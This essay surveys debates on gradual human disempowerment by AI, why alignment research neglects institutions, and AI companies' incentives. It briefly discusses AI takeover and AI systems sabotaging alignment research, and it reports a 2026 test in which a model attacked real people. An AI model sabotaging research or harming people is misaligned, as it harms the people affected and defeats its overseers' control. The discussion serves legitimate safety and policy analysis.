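Suppose a town of 100 people produces £10 million a year. All 100 share £6 million equally as wages, and the other £4 million is profit for the ten of them who are owners. AI then takes over all the work, and output stays the same. Total human income has not changed, but the ten owners now receive all of it and the other 90 people receive nothing. A 60 per cent tax on profits, shared equally among all 100, would give everyone exactly what they had before.

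This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. It is less reassuring for the 90 people without shares, who could once have gone on strike and now depend entirely on the tax. The critic suggests that the state could avoid redistributing income every year by giving everyone money to invest and letting them spend only the returns. In the comments, someone on Kulveit's side replied that property rights need a state to enforce them, so people would rely more on an institution that had less reason to serve them. The critic answered that property already depends completely on the state.

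The same reply argued that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in what happens to it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs accepted a smaller role. If people lost power to AI in the same way, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover, and they would be more likely to notice it.

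Loyal AI advisers might help people use the power they have. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, but one of them explains in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* why this would not be enough. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces a stronger legal team, but a clever person can sometimes outwit human lawyers. A cheap AI model would probably lose to an expensive one. A company's agents could also all work towards the same goal, while millions of personal agents would serve people who want different things.

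Some readers were more hopeful. One thought that personal agents could coordinate much better than people do now, and another proposed a giant parliament where every citizen had an equally powerful AI representative. There is little evidence either way. The research group behind the reply had tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different strengths, but cut nearly all of that work for lack of money. The reply's author's best guess is that people would also need a state committed to protecting their influence, so they would still depend on an institution.

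### Does the process need misaligned AI?

The critic doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if AI systems reliably did what their operators wanted and told them the truth. Their advisers would warn them of the danger, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. A small elite would probably keep its power while everyone else lost theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the chance of all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is only a guess, but the reasoning behind it is strong.

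Kulveit's side replied that nobody controls a large institution as completely as this argument assumes. Presidents and chief executives often serve the institutions they nominally run, and a government's AI systems would probably be loyal to the government as an organisation. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. The critic asked why the people in charge would not notice and change the systems' goals.

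Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". The Robodebt software was directly aligned, since it calculated debts in the way officials intended, but it was not socially aligned. A truthful AI adviser might not have prevented the scheme, because officials went ahead against their own lawyers' advice.

The critic recognised this problem and tried to make the argument stronger. AI companies might find that customers prefer flattery to unwelcome truths, and gradually stop selling systems that warn them about the future. People might also adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, because those who do get ahead. The critic found this version more convincing than expected, but still thought culture was unlikely to change so much, because employees and governments would have good reasons to want truthful AI for their own use.

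It is also unclear whether AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. Once millions of AI systems can do alignment research, they may soon solve the problem. If they sabotage the research instead, they are seriously misaligned, and the danger is a more familiar kind of AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is aligned enough to be trusted with most work but not enough to look after people's interests.

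### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out most of what people do when they feel threatened. It includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but neglects feedback that could slow it, such as protest and political conflict. People also act on what they expect. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the prospect of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before anyone has built such AI.

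He is right that the scenario contains too little conflict, but more conflict would not necessarily help, because two governments that fear each other might automate faster. Resistance also needs some source of power. Robodebt's victims could go to court, and courts might work just as well in an automated economy, but strikes would be less effective.

The critic suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them. This makes sense if people keep their influence while they wait, but not if they lose it before the danger becomes obvious. Which is more likely depends on how quickly people who lose economic power also lose political power, and nobody has measured this for AI. Researchers could begin by tracking the share of a government's revenue that comes from people's work, and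 whether its policies respond less to voters as that share falls.

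## Why has alignment research paid institutions little attention?

Few alignment researchers work on questions like these. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of papers and blog posts into about 70 research agendas and estimates how many full-time workers most of them have. One agenda, *Aligning what?*, extends beyond the individual AI system to markets, cultures, institutions that use AI, and even competing drives within one AI. The review estimates that it has 5 to 10 workers. Reverse-engineering neural networks, which means working out what calculations a trained model performs, has an estimated 100 to 200, or 10 to 40 times as many.

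| Research agenda | Estimated full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Training current models to behave as intended ("iterative alignment") | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Attacking models to find their weaknesses | More than 100 |
| Testing whether models secretly pursue their own goals | 30–60 |
| Tools for aligning several AI systems at once | 10–15 |
| Making AI reflect the values of many different groups | 5–15 |
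| Institutions, markets and cultures ("Aligning what?") | 5–10 |
| Fitting AI into good human practices and institutions ("aligning to context") | 5 |
| A mathematical theory of aligned agents (the "learning-theoretic agenda") | 3 |

These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and gave no estimate for eleven agendas. The rows also overlap, since the people behind full-stack alignment appear under both "Aligning what?" and "aligning to context". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 16 staff at the AI Objectives Institute alone, which the review puts under "Aligning what?". But the analysis classes the institute as non-technical, so the two counts may separate technical from non-technical work differently.

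The review's scope matters more than these errors. According to its *Methodology* page, it covers technical work up to 30 November 2025 and leaves out policy, strategy, standards and legislation, so someone who spent the whole year on how to regulate AI companies would not appear in it. Interest in institutions has also grown since then. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes seven principles for the institutions that govern how AI agents deal with one another, and calls for research comparing different arrangements. Shen and colleagues' experiments on teams of AI agents also date from 2026.

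Conference papers show a similar pattern. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, and only 28 were about governance and strategy. About 1 per cent were studies of people, and 0.8 per cent used evidence from AI systems in use. Researchers would need both kinds of evidence to find out why an institution ignores warnings. People who study governance may publish in law journals or policy reports instead, so these figures probably understate the amount of governance research.

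### Safety and ethics researchers

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, give institutions more attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the society and organisations that produced the system and favour remedies such as regulation. If the two groups worked together, alignment researchers would probably hear more about institutions.

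Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. Of the collaborations among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 per cent were between people in the same group.

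Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent, so the two groups are further apart than chance would explain.

The 83 per cent figure probably overstates the divide, because 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that links between the two groups depend on a few well-connected people, since the top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when the labels are shuffled, those authors still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths, so this is mostly a feature of the whole network and is little evidence of a divide. Co-authorship data also don't capture researchers who read one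 another's work without writing together.

Researchers on each side of the divide mostly show indifference to the other in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that 95.4 per cent of the papers they classified did not engage with the other side at all, and only 32 papers, less than 1 per cent, were openly confrontational. Hostility is still a popular explanation for the divide. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and some engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to put into practice. This hostility may contribute to the divide, since people who dislike one another may avoid engaging at all.

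In one of the harsher papers, Silva argues that safety researchers neglect racism because their movement has intellectual roots in eugenics. The neglect is clear, since none of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities. But counting papers can't show why researchers left something out, so Silva's claim about the cause needs other evidence, as does any explanation of why they have paid institutions little attention.

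### A field that began with one powerful machine

The best-documented explanation is historical. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a response to a possible "arbitrarily capable intelligent agent" that its designers could not control. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 to work on this danger. In 2003 Bostrom described a machine that harms everyone by pursuing its goal of making paperclips. Roytburg and Miller trace how a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into a technical programme. An engineer can study the paper's five problems in a single machine without knowing who owns it. They are harmful side effects, cheating on rewards, supervision, safe exploration and coping with unfamiliar situations.

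This history still affects what counts as AI safety. A simple definition would include any project that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, but *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that researchers and organisations in the field often talk as if its scope were different. A reform that stopped a welfare department from sending out false debt notices by computer would meet the simple definition, but few people in the field would call it AI safety research.

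New alignment researchers tend to learn the same idea of the problem. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum posts about making them safer. They consider this path very close to real ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that such a close community may come to think too much alike.

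The history explains what the first alignment researchers studied, but not why others have been slow to change direction. Christiano and Critch both came from this community and had written about automated companies by 2021, so anyone who wanted to work on institutions had existing work to start from.

### What computer scientists can do cheaply

Training may be part of the reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than those who study governance or AI's effects on society. Compared with the researchers on social effects, they also saw less advantage in studying people over using purely technical methods. They rated uncertainty about methods as a barrier to research on people at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the researchers on social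 effects rated it at 0.87.

Advisers can add to the problem. One doctoral student said their adviser cared only about better test scores and more powerful AI. The student planned to slip the topics they thought important into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

But lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, because researchers in every discipline valued research on people more than they practised it. Overall, they rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by lack of money. One interviewee estimated that a paper based on computer experiments costs less than $1,000. Another had designed a $300,000 study of how people work with AI, but the funding fell through when a grant ended. A third said that fieldwork depends on partnerships and can take ten times as long to produce a smaller study.

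Bo and colleagues asked about interviews, experiments and other research on people, not specifically about institutions. They also recruited mainly through a conference that brings the disciplines together, so the technical researchers they interviewed were probably more open to other methods than most. Still, studying a bank or a ministry would probably be at least as slow as the fieldwork their interviewees described, and the researcher would need the institution's permission.

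### Employers, donors and universities

AI companies pay for a large share of alignment research. Arb Research counts more than 500 people under iterative alignment, and most of them work in the companies' own teams, where they make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Companies have a reason to pay for this work, because customers want models that do as they are told, but they have less reason to pay for research on whether competition between companies is harmful.

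Some direct evidence also suggests that employers influence what researchers choose to study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said. This is one anonymous account from one company, and he was talking about embarrassing findings in general. His account makes it plausible that companies discourage research on their own incentives, but it does not explain why their researchers ignore other institutions.

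Company funding doesn't prevent researchers from studying institutions either. Arb Research lists OpenAI among the funders of "aligning to context", and Google DeepMind among the funders of work that derives an AI's values from a kind of social contract. These projects are small, but a company that wanted to keep researchers away from the whole subject would not fund them.

Outside the companies, much of the money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. The largest that Transformer names, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It also funds Transformer and paid for the Shallow review. When a field has so few donors, their preferences can affect what many people work on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and opposes interpretability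 research, has blamed a surge of interest in it on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. *AI safety undervalues founders* offers another possible explanation, that the field's culture rewards "lone genius" technical work more than coordinating people.

Alignment research also developed somewhat apart from universities. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded it as "very fringe". Many researchers published on LessWrong, an online forum, instead of in journals. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual academic conferences, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

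This distance can lead researchers to duplicate earlier work. Academics who study language technology complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods, much as AI researchers have given new names to old ideas from mechanism design. But the distance probably explains little of why alignment research has neglected institutions. Silva's 2,182 safety papers all appeared at academic conferences, and hardly any were about governance. Moving alignment research into computer science departments would not have drawn much more attention to institutions, because that would have required closer contact with departments of law, economics and sociology.

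### Politics and good relations

A long-standing saying on LessWrong, "politics is the mind-killer", comes from an essay by Yudkowsky about how badly people reason when they defend their own side. The saying may have discouraged some members from writing about governments, but no one has measured whether it did. It does not explain well why researchers neglected companies and markets, which Christiano and Critch discussed on the same forum.

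There is better evidence that researchers wanted to stay on good terms with AI companies. In 2022 Scott Alexander asked on his blog Astral Codex Ten why people who feared AI did not treat its developers the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He thought they would lose a lot by doing so, because the companies funded safety teams well and gave them access to the latest models. A campaign against AI research might also turn other AI researchers against safety, just as oil workers resent environmentalists.

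Alexander also feared that such a campaign would harm the wrong companies. Shame works best on people who already care, so the more safety-minded developers would slow down and others would overtake them. Using made-up dates, he asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

Alexander knew the community well and found these reasons convincing, so at least some people probably acted on them. But they only count against attacking AI companies, not against studying banks, welfare departments or markets in general.

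### Leaving it to AI governance

Alignment researchers may also assume that institutions are someone else's job. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. The second group includes about 50 people at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The estimates are partly guesswork based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and some readers thought they were too low. Even so, the number of people working on AI and institutions must be far higher than the 5 to 10 in the Shallow review.

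A division of labour makes sense today, but it does not explain the earlier neglect. The same author estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, so technical researchers had far fewer people to leave the subject to. No one seems to have asked alignment researchers whether they chose technical work because others were covering institutions.

The two groups may also overlook problems that fall between their fields. Most AI governance concerns the laws and organisations that steer AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem that runs largely in the other direction, in which AI changes states and economies that no longer need human workers. Studying it requires some understanding of both AI systems and institutions, so a person trained in only one could reasonably leave it to the other group.

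### Superintelligence gets little direct attention either

In June 2026, two AI safety researchers, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), pointed out a different gap. They wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligence, but took no view on whether this was a mistake. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center (which works on an idea of Christiano's), parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. They said most other people in AI safety were testing what models can do, assessing risks, working on policy or making current models behave. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and acknowledged that much of this work, perhaps all of it, was meant to help align superintelligence indirectly.

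One reply to *PSA* put the number of people doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred". It counted people who study how to supervise, interpret and test current models, because many of the lessons would probably apply to more powerful ones. Others thought that superintelligent systems would be too different for those lessons to apply. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models, and nobody can check that yet.

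On the narrower count, there is about as little research on superintelligence as on institutions. Similarly, in Silva's figures, only 28 of the safety papers were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or ways to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. The same number were about governance and strategy. Both results would be hard to explain if most researchers still chose what to study based on the idea of a single superintelligent machine.

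A better explanation for the present neglect is that researchers choose problems they can work on now. They can train, attack and examine an existing language model quickly, often for little money, and publish the results within months. A commenter on *PSA* noted that such work looks more exciting as AI improves, because the practical problems get closer. Theories of superintelligence are hard to test because the machine doesn't exist yet. Human institutions exist, but researchers can't rerun a ministry with one rule changed, as they can a team of AI agents, which may be why AI organisations are attracting attention first.

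## Should alignment researchers give institutional harms more attention?

Few alignment researchers study institutions, but this is a mistake only if some of them would do more good studying institutions than doing their current work.

### Reasons to do more

India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, covers more than 1.3 billion people. It is part of a set of digital services that gave hundreds of millions of people without bank accounts access to finance. But Aadhaar sometimes fails to recognise people, who can then lose food rations, pensions and welfare. Low-caste, tribal and migrant communities suffer most. Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), call India's experience a cautionary tale. Harms like these are already happening and don't depend on anyone building a superintelligence.

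Researchers who work on institutions can also see whether their ideas help real people, whereas nobody can yet measure how well a method for aligning superintelligence works. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that today's most powerful systems are large institutions such as governments and firms, which already use technology for public deliberation. One tool, Pol.is, groups people by their opinions and finds statements that opposing groups both support. The social network X uses a similar principle to choose which users' notes appear on misleading posts. According to Weyl and colleagues, these notes roughly halve the resharing of those posts.

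Such tests take longer than experiments on a language model. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* reports on an August 2026 meeting where people discussed pilot projects that could start within six to twelve months. They broadly agreed that cities and states were the easiest places to begin.

The meeting took its name from reverse alignment, an idea of the economist Glen Weyl and his co-authors. It means redesigning institutions, norms, skills and governance so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. The group argues that without these changes, even perfectly aligned AI could do serious harm. Firms might reorganise work faster than people can retrain, and AI might produce documents and decisions faster than anyone can check them. Governments might become much more powerful without becoming any easier to challenge.

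If a minister wants to investigate 10,000 critics but has staff for only 50, the shortage protects the other 9,950. An AI system that did exactly what the minister asked could investigate all 10,000, and making it more obedient would increase the danger.

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a similar argument in 2025 about nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons reliably work as their owners intend, but they endanger everyone because of the institutions that control them. Casper therefore wanted the AI safety community to put government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation first. He also warned that progress on alignment could speed up AI development and make deliberate misuse more harmful.

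Work on present harms might also win AI safety more support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. However, voters who want to protect jobs may not care about funding alignment research, so wider concern about AI could bring the field few new allies.

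### Reasons not to

If advanced AI could kill everyone or take permanent control, a small reduction in that risk might outweigh a great deal of good done by reforming banks and welfare departments. There may also be too little time for such reforms. Governments took about half a century to get leaded petrol out of cars, and Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that societies needed decades of investment to adapt to industrialisation and electricity. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, most institutional reforms that begin now will come too late to affect it.

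In a comment on Casper's essay, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that technical work remains necessary even if institutions also need reform. Inventing better precautions for research on dangerous viruses is still worthwhile, even though some laboratories don't take adequate precautions. Casper replied that people are probably already good enough at alignment. That was easier to believe in 2025, before Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test in 2026. The comparison with nuclear weapons holds only if AI does what its owners want.

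Another commenter expected that AI much smarter than people would make most of today's institutional problems obsolete within a few decades, because greater intelligence would make coordination easier. That seems too optimistic, because people can ignore good advice, as the officials behind Robodebt did.

Economists, lawyers, journalists and campaigners already work on institutions, and most of them know far more about the subject than alignment researchers do. Reporters and courts did much to end the harm at Wells Fargo and in Robodebt without needing a theory of AI. A third commenter worked on technical safety because they were relatively good at it, but gave almost all their donations to improving AI governance. This seems a sensible way to support work that other people can do better.

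Technical people sometimes have skills that are useful for institutional reform. Engineers developed the open process that still sets many internet standards, and volunteer programmers in Taiwan built tools for public consultation. Weyl and colleagues use both as models for reverse alignment. But their examples also include the founding of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, to which an expert on neural networks would have contributed little. Alignment researchers are probably most useful where institutions rely on software, especially AI.

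Institutional work can also be politically divisive. Almost everyone wants AI systems not to attack people, but proposals about taxes, trade unions or company law will have organised opponents. At the RadicalxChange meeting, a minority wanted to campaign for fairer redistricting, which in the United States is a fight between parties over seats. Alignment researchers who joined such fights could lose the trust of politicians whose help they need. Weyl and colleagues did assemble a coalition with varied political views, but its members had to agree only on an essay, which is easier than agreeing on a law.

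Some people object when someone answers a worry about superintelligence by claiming that corporations are the real danger. They say this derails the discussion unless the speaker first shows that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. They are right, because a bank's misconduct is not evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would be safe. Weyl has come close to changing the subject in this way. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective human systems. But the objection does not apply to the essay on reverse alignment, which accepts that AI alignment is important and calls for institutional work as well.

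It does apply to a more ambitious argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, foolish or malicious. Since there are already good reasons to guard against these failings, there is little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study superintelligence to learn which failings matter most. Humanity might also get only one chance to handle such a system correctly, whereas it has had many chances to improve banks.

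### Moving ten researchers

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes a common way to make such choices in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It considers three things:

- scale: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem;
- neglectedness: how few people, or how little money, the problem already has;
- solvability, also called tractability: what share of the problem people could expect to solve by doubling the effort.

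Multiplying them gives the value of one more researcher. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes this out in a form that translates to

The good done per extra researcher equals (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in researchers) × (% increase in researchers ÷ extra researcher).

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra researcher. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the workforce achieves about as much as the last. On this view, going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 600 to 1,200.

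Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose 600 people work on aligning AI and 10 on aligning institutions, which is close to the estimates for technical AI safety and for the agenda in *Aligning what?*. The other numbers are invented. Solving the AI problem would be worth 1,000 units of good and solving the institutional problem 100. Doubling either workforce would solve 5 per cent of its problem. If ten researchers move from AI to institutions:

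- AI loses 1,000 × 0.05 × log₂(600/590), or about 1.2 units;
- institutions gain 100 × 0.05 × log₂(20/10), or 5 units.

The move does about four times as much good as harm, even though the AI problem is ten times as large. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loss to AI | Gain to institutions | Should they move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.2 | 5.0 | Yes |
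| The researchers are only a quarter as useful on institutions as people already there | 1.2 | 1.6 | Yes, narrowly |
| The AI problem is 100 times as large, not 10 | 12.1 | 5.0 | No |
| Another 990 people elsewhere already do equally useful work on institutions | 1.2 | 0.07 | No |

The answer depends most on how many people already work on institutions. It reverses once outsiders do as much useful work as about 45 full-time researchers, and far more than 45 economists and lawyers study institutions. 80,000 Hours would count only the ten specialists and lower solvability from 5 per cent to about 0.07 per cent, but the result would be the same.

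The case for moving alignment researchers to work on institutions in general is weak. It is stronger for narrow problems that outsiders have not taken up, such as what goes wrong when a welfare department gives its casework to a team of AI agents. But 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as fighting malaria looks better than improving global health. A fair comparison would therefore compare the best narrow project on institutions with the best narrow project on AI.

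Scale also matters. In this example the answer reverses if the AI problem is more than about 41 times as large as the institutional one, and many people who fear extinction would put the ratio much higher. But improving the futures in which humanity survives would also make the long-term future better. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the future will then be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent.

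Better institutions could help with this, since MacAskill's suggestions include improving collective decisions and preventing small groups from seizing power. He also wants AI systems to have good values, so his calculation doesn't favour institutions over AI alignment. But the calculation does show that a large risk of extinction doesn't settle the question of scale on its own. MacAskill thinks doubts about tractability are the best argument against his view. These doubts are serious, because it is much harder to know how to make a distant future excellent than how to prevent a disaster.

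*Against neglectedness* argues that the method gives too little weight to people's individual talents and works badly where progress does little good until the job is finished. Institutional reform is often like that, because a bill that fails by one vote protects nobody. On talent, 80,000 Hours says that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the typical person, so an excellent interpretability researcher should probably stay in the field even if a mediocre one should move.

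### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics in AI ethics say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If they are right, alignment research has a downside that the example leaves out.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024, with samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

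Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of various outcomes.

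The headlines about existential risk worked as intended. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less clear:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
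| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of hypotheses, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second study, which would support the critics, narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third study, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

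This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care much less about present harms, though years of alarming news might have a different effect. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that existential risk does not distract from immediate harms at all. People can give both dangers the highest rating, but the time and money that researchers and funders spend on one can't be spent on the other.

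Public concern may also have little effect on which researchers get funding. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. They received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 initial grants. If the public became twice as worried about false welfare debts, those decisions would change only if the funders changed their selection criteria. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

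Some evidence bears on these questions, and most of it goes against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs even though concern about extinction was growing. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. In August 2023, a few months after warnings about extinction filled the news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in the previous grant. But nobody knows what lawmakers and donors would have done without the warnings, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs probably exist.

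None of this evidence addresses the opposite worry, that more attention to institutions would draw effort away from aligning advanced AI.

### Harms that add up

Some writers reject the choice between short-term and long-term risks because they think present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI could worsen other threats to humanity through its effects on politics and society. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

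The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the idea in most detail in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risk differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose control without any collapse.

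Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments. Countries are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve.

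One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also gives no probability for the scenario. She calls for simulations and for monitoring that could detect accumulating harms, and until these exist it is hard to say how much research the danger deserves.

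Kasirzadeh still wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, but thinks researchers should pay equal attention to how social harms combine. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, she and a co-author add that broader safety work could save lives now and build institutions better prepared for distant threats. If they are right, some projects would do both. For example, learning how to stop errors from spreading between automated agencies might protect welfare recipients this year and a power grid later.

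Under this argument, some institutional harms deserve more attention than others. It gives weight to false welfare debts if they leave people unwilling to trust the government in an emergency, but much less to fake bank accounts unless they threaten the financial system.

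## Are AI companies themselves a case of institutional misalignment?

The companies that build advanced AI matter to both sides of this debate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals pay for much of the alignment research, and they also decide how much of it to do, when a model is safe enough to release and how soon to train the next one. For people concerned mainly with institutions, these companies are among the most important to study. Their incentives also matter to people who fear only superintelligence, because a good alignment method won't help if the companies build superintelligence before the method is ready.

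These incentives can make successful alignment work dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a model is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose a release would earn the developer $100 million and be worth another $200 million to users, while a serious failure would cost the developer $400 million and everyone else $5.6 billion. If the chance of failure is 30 per cent, the developer expects to lose $20 million and does not release the model. If its alignment team then cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the developer expects to gain $60 million and releases it, but society as a whole expects to lose $300 million. Society can expect to benefit from the release only if the chance of failure is below 5 per cent.

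### Casper's comparison

In 2024, Casper compared the leading AI laboratories with the kind of AI that alignment researchers fear.

| Fear about AI | Casper's example from the laboratories |
|---|---|
| It pursues the wrong goal | They have to please investors and customers |
| It seeks power | They lobby governments, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars for hardware |
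| Nobody can see how it works | They choose what to publish and have staff sign confidentiality agreements |
| It deceives people | OpenAI called its models' copying of news articles a rare bug, although they learn by predicting existing text |
| It resists correction | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and he came back |
| It removes its own constraints | OpenAI quietly dropped a ban on military work |

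A Google DeepMind employee objected that most of this also applies to individual safety researchers, who need money too and whose values are not typical of humanity. Casper replied that a small gap between someone's goals and the public's does more harm the more power they have, and no researcher has a laboratory's money or computing power.

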